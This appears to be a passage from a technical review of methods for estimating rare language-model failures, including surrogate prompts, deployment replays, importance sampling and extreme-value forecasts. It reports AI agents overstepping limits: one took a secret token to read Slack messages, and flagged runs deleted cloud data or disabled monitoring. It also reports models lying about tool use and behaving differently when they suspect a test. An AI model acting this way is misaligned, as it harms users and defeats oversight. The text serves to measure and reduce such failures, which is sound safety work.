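Each surrogate gives a different prompt distribution, and the choice of surrogate can change the estimate more than any of the statistical errors above. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 had a 54.5% chance of over-generating on prompts built from its own embeddings and a 0.93% chance on prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B's. The difference is about 59-fold, the largest in the two main sets of results. Eshra and colleagues describe the changes as reaching "two orders of magnitude", which would be 100-fold.

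The direction of the change also varies. Prompts from a model's own embeddings made GPT-OSS-20B about 17 times as likely to over-generate, but made Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B less than a quarter as likely. The "own" columns therefore cannot be used to rank the models. In those columns, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 appears 29 times as likely to over-generate as Mistral-7B, but on the common prompts Mistral-7B is about ten times as likely as Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2.

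Closely related surrogates can also disagree. Eshra and colleagues tested the two newest models with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an older model from the same family as Qwen3-0.6B. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated probability of over-generation rose only from 0.072 to 0.086, but that of repetition fell about 56-fold, from 0.050 to 0.00088. Estimates can also disagree when the target and surrogate share a vocabulary, as Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-0.6B do. Qwen3-14B's two over-generation estimates are close, as Eshra and colleagues point out, but its two repetition estimates differ by a factor of about 15.

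Prompt length also matters. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, Qwen3-14B's probability of over-generation fell from 0.010 for prompts of 20 surrogate tokens to 0.00086 for prompts of 80, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's rose from 0.135 to 0.260. The DeepSeek model was about 14 times as likely as Qwen3-14B to over-generate on the short prompts and about 300 times as likely on the long ones. With prompt length held at 40 tokens, using 400 random numbers instead of 100 raised Qwen3-14B's estimate from 0.00077 to 0.0055.

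To test what the embedding geometry contributes, Eshra and colleagues also compared their map with a plain random projection from earlier work on finding prompts that overload chatbots. Each of four models served as its own surrogate, and both maps used the same 100 random lists.

| Model | Median length, RARETRAP map | Median length, plain projection |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 20,003 (limit) | 592 |
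| Qwen3.5-9B | 20,003 (limit) | 2,369 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 950 | 927 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 70 | 125 |

For DeepSeek's model, the medians hardly differ, but at least a quarter of responses reached the limit with the RARETRAP map, while 95% stayed below about 1,940 tokens with the plain projection. OLMo-3-7B mostly showed the opposite pattern. Eshra and colleagues conclude that the embedding geometry generally shifts the distribution towards more severe responses. That helps with finding failures, but a higher failure rate doesn't make a prompt distribution more representative. The plain projection lacks both centring and stretching, so the comparison also can't show which of them matters.

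One possible explanation is "glitch tokens", which a model rarely or never saw in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) reports that they can cause garbled output. Rumbelow and Watkins first noticed such tokens near the centre of the embedding space in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J (*SolidGoldMagikarp II*). RARETRAP starts from the average embedding and stays fairly close to it, so it may select many of the surrogate's glitch tokens. A target that is its own surrogate would then receive the tokens it handles worst. This would fit the results for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 and GPT-OSS-20B, but not those for Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B. Eshra and colleagues did not test this explanation, but an evaluator could do so by removing known glitch tokens from the surrogate's vocabulary and repeating the runs.

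### The prompts and what the numbers are for

RARETRAP's prompts are strings of unrelated tokens, often in several scripts. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning's response to one prompt listed musical notation, Tibetan, Javanese, Korean and Canadian Aboriginal syllabics among the prompt's contents. The stretching and rotations don't put words in grammatical order, so the prompts rarely contain a request.

A good reply would be a short message asking what the user meant, and the models often wrote one but then kept going. Qwen3.5-9B drafted a suitable message, labelled it "Final Output" and then kept revising it until it reached the limit. GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly wrote "Wait, I'm stuck" before returning to the same reasoning. Mistral-7B invented both sides of a conversation about US history. These failures could be expensive, but the experiment does not show how often they happen when someone asks a clear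 question.

Eshra and colleagues say that estimates vary between surrogates because each surrogate defines a different quantity, and that there is no single underlying failure rate. They present the figures as controlled reference measures, to be compared only when the surrogate, prompt length and number of random numbers are the same. They also argue that a well-aligned model should keep severe behaviour rare under every surrogate's distribution.

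This is a reasonable standard for resource use, since anyone can send gibberish to a public chatbot, by accident or to run up the provider's costs. But meeting it would still leave most prompts untested, because every surrogate that uses this map produces similar text.

Within those limits, a developer could use RARETRAP to compare two versions of a model, or to collect severe cases and check whether a fix works. Eshra and colleagues suggest using the collected prompts as training data, but leave open whether an improvement would carry over to other settings. Training a model to answer unreadable text with one short question could bring RARETRAP's estimate for it close to zero, but the model might still loop on a maths problem, as the reasoning models in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* did.

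## Can past conversations supply the distribution?

A company that already runs a chatbot has millions of recorded prompts and can send them to its next model before release. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI turned this into a forecasting method called deployment simulation. Recorded prompts lack the mathematical conveniences of RARETRAP's prompts, but real users wrote them, and the company can later check its forecast against real traffic.

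### Replaying a conversation

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message. This is the conversation prefix.
2. Have the new model, the candidate, write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Freeze the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and have an automated grader find the share of replies that show it. That share is the forecast.
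5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real replies and compare.

Let D_old be the distribution of prefixes under the current model and D_new the distribution after release, and let q(h) be the chance that the candidate misbehaves in its reply to prefix h. The replays estimate

Σ D_old(h) · q(h), summed over all prefixes h,

while the company wants to know

Σ D_new(h) · q(h).

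The two agree if people bring the same mix of conversations to the new model, and if the model behaves in a replay as it would in use. Neither condition holds exactly. For example, the old model wrote the earlier replies in each prefix, whereas in a real conversation the new model would have written them. Williams and colleagues generate only one reply per prefix, because simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in early trials.

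They studied the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 200,000 conversations from each of the first three and 700,000 from the last. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment and extremist propaganda, and most of the other nine are kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies.

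The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts in March 2026, before release, then made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day, so the final forecasts were blind, but they were completed after the model's release.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

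| Category | Previous model's real rate | Forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast across all the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. That forecast was 21 times too low and also had the direction wrong.

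Williams and colleagues compared the method with two simpler ones. The first uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Among the disallowed-content categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the test set's six misses were for extremism, where every model scored zero, so the test set predicted no change. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecast. The replays got all four right and the test set got two. With the smaller changes included, the replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and the test set in 16.

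The second simple method, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one, was harder to beat. The main test scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of failures. The replays did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the result did not support the researchers' hypothesis that the replays would do better overall (p = 0.66). An earlier version of the analysis had looked more favourable to the replays, partly because someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

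The replays did predict the real rate better than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories where that rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these changes, but nobody can identify those categories before release, and an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on them.

Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 if GPT-5.2's rates are used as the forecast.

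None of these results provides much evidence about rare behaviour. In the main test, the error on fabricated facts counted about 70 times as much as the improvement on extremism. The extremism forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 also rests on only two or three flagged replies from roughly 200,000 replays.

### Replay error and prefix shift

A forecast can go wrong because the replay does not reproduce the conditions of real use (replay error), or because people start having different conversations (prefix shift). Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. Write R(old) for GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes, and R(own) for its rate on its own. Then

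real rate / forecast = [real rate / R(own)] × [R(own) / R(old)].

In the first bracket, the model and the mix of conversations are the same, so any difference comes from the replay. In the second, only the prefixes differ.

Replay error caused most of the largest misses. With perfect replays, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so for calculator hacking the replay conditions alone made the behaviour look at least eight times too rare. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they say they have since fixed the problem. In some categories the two errors partly cancelled, so an accurate forecast does not prove that the replays were faithful.

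A developer cannot calculate R(own) until after release, but it can replay the current model on that model's own prefixes and compare the result with the known rate. If the replay gave a third of the known rate for a behaviour, the developer could multiply the new model's forecast by three. This assumes that replay distorts the rate by the same factor for both models, which may not hold if the new one uses its tools differently.

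The small prefix shift is encouraging, but the products compared were similar and were released within about seven months of each other. Williams and colleagues warn that the method may not work as well if a model's capabilities change suddenly. They also found signs that using only the most recent conversations would reduce the shift.

### Can the model tell that it is a replay?

Models easily identify standard tests, as the earlier comparison with real conversations showed. Williams and colleagues read the reasoning behind GPT-5.2's guesses and found that the model mostly relied on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Replayed conversations have these features only when real ones do. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replays and 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The real conversations it mistook for tests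 largely involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Agents can behave worse in safety tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and a false description had the opposite effect to a true one. An evaluator therefore can't simply raise the measured failure rate on the assumption that agents behave better when they suspect a test. Realistic prompts remove the need to guess the size and direction of the correction.

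### Agents and later releases

Agents are harder to replay because the outside state they act on is hard to reconstruct, so Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the agent's tools. The simulating model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

The researchers tested the simulator on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex. A judge model was given a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, which is about what guessing would give. The researchers had tuned the simulator over eight rounds against this kind of judge, so another judge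 might detect differences that this one missed.

OpenAI has also used replays in the safety reports it publishes with new models. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), evaluators replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations and estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies might break the company's harassment policy before any other safeguards acted. The card calls the method "still experimental" and notes that its biases are sometimes significant. These biases showed up when GPT-5.4's replays gave different rates from its real traffic.

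By September, OpenAI was using replays to compare agents. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), evaluators ran GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. In one of the flagged Astra runs, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

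That is a reduction of 53%, although with counts this small the true figure could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. Using the same tasks makes the comparison fairer, but the rates depend heavily on the set-up. The GPT-5.5 card gives a rate of 0.01% for the same severity level. By then OpenAI had expanded its list of misbehaviour from six categories to 11, and the tasks were different, so the two cards do not show that agents became more dangerous.

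Astra's replays were also less convincing than the chat replays. Its reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI points out that several models produced that traffic, and puts more weight on a comparison in which a judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. Excluding tasks where either model voiced a suspicion gave a similar result, with 57% fewer serious flags for Astra, but this does not remove cases where a model suspected a test without writing it down.

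OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), from December, still lists deployment simulation among the company's methods.

### A public substitute

Independent evaluators cannot replay private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 to people who agreed to the release of their anonymised conversations. WildChat provides a reference distribution of real prompts that anyone can resample and test on any company's model.

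Replaying 100,000 of these chats gave forecasts that were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two GPT-5-series models would misbehave less often in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's hidden reasoning either. Withholding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar misconduct from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but that difference could be due to chance.

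Old chat data did surprisingly well in the companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at about the rate seen in real use, although the chats date from before any model was known to do it. Across five OpenAI models, 95% of the WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

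The forecasts were weakest for behaviour that involves tools or long tasks, such as false claims to have finished a job. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in six such categories were about 37 times those in the rest, though that figure can't be on the same scale as their average error of 3.6-fold for all eight misconduct categories. The weakness is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled chats contain no more than two user messages and 3% consist of a single greeting.

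Sheahan and Carroll also sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations, and for these the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. The WildChat results may reflect a general tendency that extends to serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more cautious reading, in which common faults such as made-up facts largely determine both rankings. That reading seems safer when the concern is rare failures, since a behaviour that occurs once in 5,000 replies might not appear in a sample of 10,000. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but this doesn't rule out the bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

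### Why the tail stays out of reach

OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen about 12,500 times a day.

Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more data than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. A behaviour that occurs in about one in 35,000 conversations would be expected to appear 20 times, and has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. The audit found nothing new, but this provides little evidence about rarer behaviours.

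A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. If it did appear once, the plain estimate would be one in a million, ten times too high. If it did not appear, the 3/n rule would only put its rate below about three in a million, and that bound does not account for replay error or prefix shift.

Grading errors also matter more when failures are rare. If one reply in ten million is a real failure, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a million will produce ten false alarms for every real failure. People can check a handful of flagged replies, but not the millions that the grader passed.

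Some failures would stay hidden however many replays the company ran. If the candidate can control a user's bank account and no earlier model could, old conversations will contain no requests to use that ability. Old prefixes might also stop at tasks the previous model could not finish, while the new model would carry on into situations nobody has recorded.

### Oversampling risky conversations

For rare failures in familiar kinds of conversation, Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling, which they have not yet tested. The evaluator sorts traffic into groups, or strata, replays more conversations from the risky ones, and then corrects for having done so. If stratum s makes up a share W_s of traffic, and k_s of its n_s replays fail, the estimate is

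p = Σ W_s · (k_s / n_s), summed over all strata.

Suppose 0.1% of conversations involve an agent with permission to delete data, and the agent wrongly deletes something in one of every 10,000 such conversations. If nothing else goes wrong, p is one in ten million. The table compares two ways of using a million replays.

| Stratum | Share of traffic | Replays in proportion to traffic | Expected failures | Replays split equally | Expected failures |
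|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can delete data | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 500,000 | 50 |
| Everything else | 99.9% | 999,000 | 0 | 500,000 | 0 |

With the equal split, 50 failures give an estimated failure rate of 0.001 × 50/500,000, or one in ten million, with a relative error of about 14%. The same total number of replays, allocated proportionally, would usually produce no failures.

But the 500,000 clean replays from the remaining conversations only show that their failure rate is below about six in a million. That is 60 times the estimate for the risky stratum and twice the bound the proportional sample would have given. The low total is therefore believable only if the evaluator has some other reason to think the remaining conversations are safe. Stratified sampling measures a suspected danger precisely but is a weaker check for unsuspected ones.

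The evaluator must also recognise a risky conversation from its prefix, before the candidate replies, and know how common such conversations are. Finding 500,000 different conversations in a stratum that makes up 0.1% of traffic requires sorting through about 500 million. OpenAI has that much traffic, although its study used only 1.3 million conversations.

If the same share of WildChat's million chats qualified, an outsider would find about 1,000 prefixes. The real number is probably far lower, because the chats contain little agent work. Replaying each of the 1,000 prefixes 500 times would also give 500,000 replies. If every prefix carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a wrongful deletion, this would work just as well and produce about 50 failures. But if the agent always failed on one prefix in 10,000 and never on the others, there would be about a 90% chance that the 1,000 included no failing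 prefix, and the extra replays would add no information.

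## Does measuring one prompt at a time avoid the problem?

An evaluator who sends the same prompt x to a model many times measures its per-prompt probability, q(x), without needing a prompt distribution. Only the response is random, and the model defines its distribution exactly. The probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, written P(y | x), is the product of the response's token probabilities. Changing the temperature changes those probabilities, so it can also change q(x).

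Sometimes q(x) is enough. If a company's software sends a model the same prompt a million times a day, the expected number of failures per day is 1,000,000 × q(x). A general-purpose chatbot receives mostly different prompts, so its evaluator still has to combine the values of q(x) for many prompts into p.

### Counting harmful responses to one request

Counting failures for one prompt requires only black-box access, but it takes many samples. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests, or 3.13 million per model. This produced harmful answers to many more requests than greedy decoding did. For the small model Llama-3.2-1B, the share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 16.6% to 99.5%.

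The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples the order reversed.

Grading errors could inflate these figures. If the judge model wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one false flag in 10,000 samples. Only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B got any flag, which suggests that the judge's error rate on plain refusals is lower than that. The rate may be higher on replies that partly engage with a request.

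### Importance sampling from an altered copy

To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling over responses instead of prompts. They sampled responses from a copy of the model whose activations they had altered so that it refuses harmful requests less often. They weighted each harmful response y to a prompt x by P(y | x)/G(y | x), where P is the original model's probability of writing that response and G is the copy's.

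Long responses can have very uneven weights, just as long prompts can. Angell and colleagues control this with three settings:

- The strength of the alteration. A stronger one makes harmful responses more common but takes the copy further from the original.
- A mixing share. The copy's probabilities are blended with the original's at every token. If the original contributes 10% of the blend, no single token's ratio can exceed 10.
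- A switching point. The copy writes only the opening of the response and the original model finishes it. Every token after the switch has a ratio of 1, so only the opening affects the weight.

They chose the settings with the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests, then used the same copy for every request. With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Overall, they report that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

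The method also worked on milder faults. For 20 leading questions that invited flattery and 20 that invited made-up facts, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was largest where the fault was rarest.

These checks do not reach very low probabilities. A request with a true probability of one in 1,000 produces about ten failures in 10,000 samples, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.0005 to 0.0018. Angell and colleagues also left out every request for which direct sampling found no failures, which leaves about 56 of the 313 requests for Olmo-3-7B. Some of their estimates are far lower than anything they could check, including one of 5 × 10^-12. An estimate that low could be correct, or the altered copy might not reproduce the main way the original model fails.

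An outsider cannot use this method on a commercial model, because it requires the weights to make the copy and the token probabilities to calculate the ratios. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions might need only token probabilities and the ability to supply the start of a response.

### Other ways to reach rare responses

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a Markov chain of responses to one prompt. Each step cuts the current response at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to its score. The paper tests this on a small model that writes children's stories, to find out how often it produces text that is very hard to read. The chain reached scores that did not occur in about four million direct samples. Many of the worst responses repeated a syllable such as "ru" dozens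 of times.

Dorman and colleagues point out that this method needs only the model's completions, which makes it the closest of these methods to black-box. However, the interface must let the evaluator supply a partial response for the model to continue. The rarest estimates have no independent check, and some changed substantially when the researchers doubled the length of the chains. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities below about one in 100,000, it found no examples.

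Their own method, iterative unalignment, repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to make the event more common, while a penalty keeps the altered model close to the original. They tested it on more than 300 events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events below one in ten million involving the presence of particular tokens, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the compute used for training. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average across these events.

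Iterative unalignment can also work with a yes-or-no event, where subset simulation cannot make progress, because the evaluator supplies a separate signal to guide the search. In Yang and colleagues' example, an agent gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. The signal could reward the delete command alone, even though many attempts would fail for lack of permission. These attempts waste samples but do not bias the estimate. A signal that omits one route to the failure is more dangerous, because the estimate will then usually be too low.

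Some methods generate many responses in parallel and concentrate on the promising ones. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) does this with a learned function that estimates from a partial response how promising the finished one will be. *Adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo for rare events estimation in language models* (2026) adds a series of levels, as in multilevel splitting.

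*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no training. Suppose 100 partial responses each carry a weight of 0.01, and five of them look more likely than the rest to end in a failure. The method copies responses from this group and drops some of the others until there are 50 of each. The group keeps its total weight of 0.05, so each member now carries 0.001 and adds that amount to the estimate if it ends in a failure. The estimate is correct on average however the evaluator groups the responses, but poor grouping makes it less precise.

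Improving on direct sampling was difficult in their tests. One prompt led a small story-writing model to produce a toxic story with a probability of about 0.0000124. With 14,336 samples per run, the best versions of the weighted ensemble, which used the model's activations to group partial responses, were about twice as efficient as direct sampling. A version that used only the toxicity score was less than half as efficient as direct sampling.

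Liu, Didier and colleagues also ran Angell and colleagues' method on this prompt. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.0000372, compared with a calculated 0.0000294 for direct sampling with the same number of samples. However, it returned zero in 11% of runs, whereas direct sampling would do so in about 84%. These results show that the 10-fold to 20-fold savings reported in the original experiments may not carry over, but they do not contradict those savings, because the model and task were different.

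On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted ensemble's average estimates were off by 14% to 26% in three categories, while those from Angell and colleagues' method were off by 31% to 129%. The probabilities being estimated ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%. At 3.8%, direct sampling with the same 1,024 samples would have a relative error of about 16%, so a more complicated method could offer little improvement there.

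The weighted ensemble has another advantage if an evaluator later decides to count more responses as failures. When the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold and reused old samples, the methods that had searched for the original event gave estimates about 60% too low. The versions of the weighted ensemble that used activations were off by about 2% or less.

Another shortcut extrapolates from a less safe model to a safer one. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blended the token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that rarely refuses. They measured how often different blends complied with a harmful request, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extended the line to the original model. The resulting estimates separated prompts that got at least one harmful response in 100,000 from those that got none as well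 as direct sampling did, using up to 30 times fewer responses. This shows that the method can rank prompts, but is weaker evidence that the estimated rates are accurate.

| Method | Access needed beyond complete responses | Reference values used to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling from an altered copy | Weights and token probabilities | 10,000 direct samples per request |
| Markov chain of new endings | Ability to continue a partial response | About 4 million direct samples |
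| Weighted ensemble | Activations and ability to continue a partial response | About 1 million direct samples for stories, 10,000 for harmful requests |
| Iterative unalignment | Weights, gradients and token probabilities | Independent estimates down to one in a billion |
| Blending with a less safe model | Token scores from both models | 100,000 direct samples per prompt |

### Small changes in wording

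Even a perfect estimate of q(x) applies only to one exact string of text. To see how much the wording matters, Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 rewrite each of the harmful requests in 25 ways. It refused to rewrite four, leaving 309 requests and 7,725 rewrites. The researchers did not ask for wording that would get round safety training, and the rewrites generally kept the original meaning.

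Rewording a request often changed the estimated probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's probability was about 0.00000013 with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst of the 25 rewrites. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be an overestimate, so the researchers also checked by direct sampling, with 100 responses to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in their worst rewording. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%.

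Because of these differences, estimating the overall risk still requires a prompt distribution. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who make that request use the worst wording, and that everyone else uses the original. The chance of a harmful response to a random person is then about 0.000028, over 200 times the figure for the original wording. Almost all of the risk comes from a wording that hardly anyone uses, and an evaluator can't find out how many people use it by measuring q more precisely.

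Conversations raise the same problem after the first message. An evaluator can fix that message, but each later one depends on how the user reacts to the model's replies. Angell and colleagues propose extending their method to conversations with a simulated user, which would supply a probability for each possible next message. Someone would have to choose that simulator, just as someone has to choose the generator when a language model writes the prompts.

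### From individual prompts to a forecast

If an evaluator can draw prompts from the right distribution, they can use per-prompt probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet appeared. Jones and colleagues do this by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a small sample. Suppose none of 1,000 prompts produces a failure when tried once. A plain count would not distinguish between them, but repeated sampling might show that the failure probability q is near zero for most and one in 10,000 for a few. How quickly q rises among those few gives some indication of how high it would be for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

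Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. One of its main results is that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution, called Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type for a transformed version of q,

ψ = −ln(−ln q),

which rises with q and can take any value, whereas q must stay between 0 and 1.

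Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The chance that none of m prompts scores above ψ is (1 − S(ψ))^m, which is close to exp(−m · S(ψ)) when S is small. If the maximum follows a Gumbel distribution, the same chance is exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β)), where μ sets the distribution's position and β its width. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

ln S(ψ) = −(ψ − μ)/β − ln m.

This is a straight line in ψ, so it can be written as ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative. The riskiest 1/n of prompts begins where S = 1/n, which gives

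ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

The paper prints a minus sign before b, apparently by mistake. To get back to a probability, the evaluator calculates q = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts start at a q of one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% at one in 10,000. Those two points determine the line:

| Riskiest share of prompts | −ln q | ψ | q at which the share starts |
|---|---|---|---|
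| 1% (measured) | 13.82 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1% (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01% (forecast) | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.0022 |
| 0.001% (forecast) | 4.09 | −1.41 | 0.017 |

The riskiest 0.1% of prompts have a q of at least 0.01%. Each tenfold reduction in the share adds about 0.41 to ψ, which multiplies −ln q by two-thirds. The worst of 100,000 prompts is a share of 0.001%, two tenfold reductions further, so it would have a q of around 1.7%.

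The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the measured points. The forecast for the riskiest 0.001% would be 3.9% if the second measurement were 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, and 0.6% if it were 0.00005. Jones and colleagues reduce this sensitivity by fitting the line to the ten highest scores, but acknowledge that the result still depends on which prompts are in the sample.

The same line can also forecast the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure across all n prompts. Jones and colleagues simulate a large set of prompts by drawing most values of q from the evaluation sample and the highest ones from the fitted line. They find that the aggregate risk can be high even when no single prompt has a high q.

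Extreme value theory does not guarantee that the Gumbel type is the right one. Jones and colleagues support the choice by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the prediction error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing effort rises. They suggest that future work could test which of the three types fits each set of prompts. The sample must also be large enough that its highest scores follow the pattern of the extreme tail.

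### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues' main experiments used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 substances. The researchers used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest q among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the ψ scores instead of a line to the top ten.

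| | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the highest q, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error in aggregate risk from 1,000 queries, in orders of magnitude | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. The Gumbel-tail forecasts of the highest q were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. With larger evaluation sets of 1,000 queries, the average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, depending on how far ahead the forecast went.

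The low share of underestimates is reassuring for safety, but it also suggests that the method tends to overshoot. A forecast that exactly matched the true cutoff for the riskiest 1/n of prompts would be too low about 63% of the time, because that is how often the highest of n values exceeds the cutoff.

To save computation, Jones and colleagues calculated only the probability that the model would produce one fixed target sentence. The model could word the same information in many other ways, so the true q for a harmful answer could be much higher. The calculation also requires token probabilities, which an evaluator with black-box access does not have.

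A smaller experiment used only sampled responses, which would be possible with black-box access. The researchers collected 100 or 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries per setting, and counted those that contained a keyword from the correct answer. Their predictions of the highest q were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the highest q would stay the same as in the evaluation set gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. But with 500 responses, the smallest measurable probability above zero is 0.2%, so the experiment tested fairly common failures.

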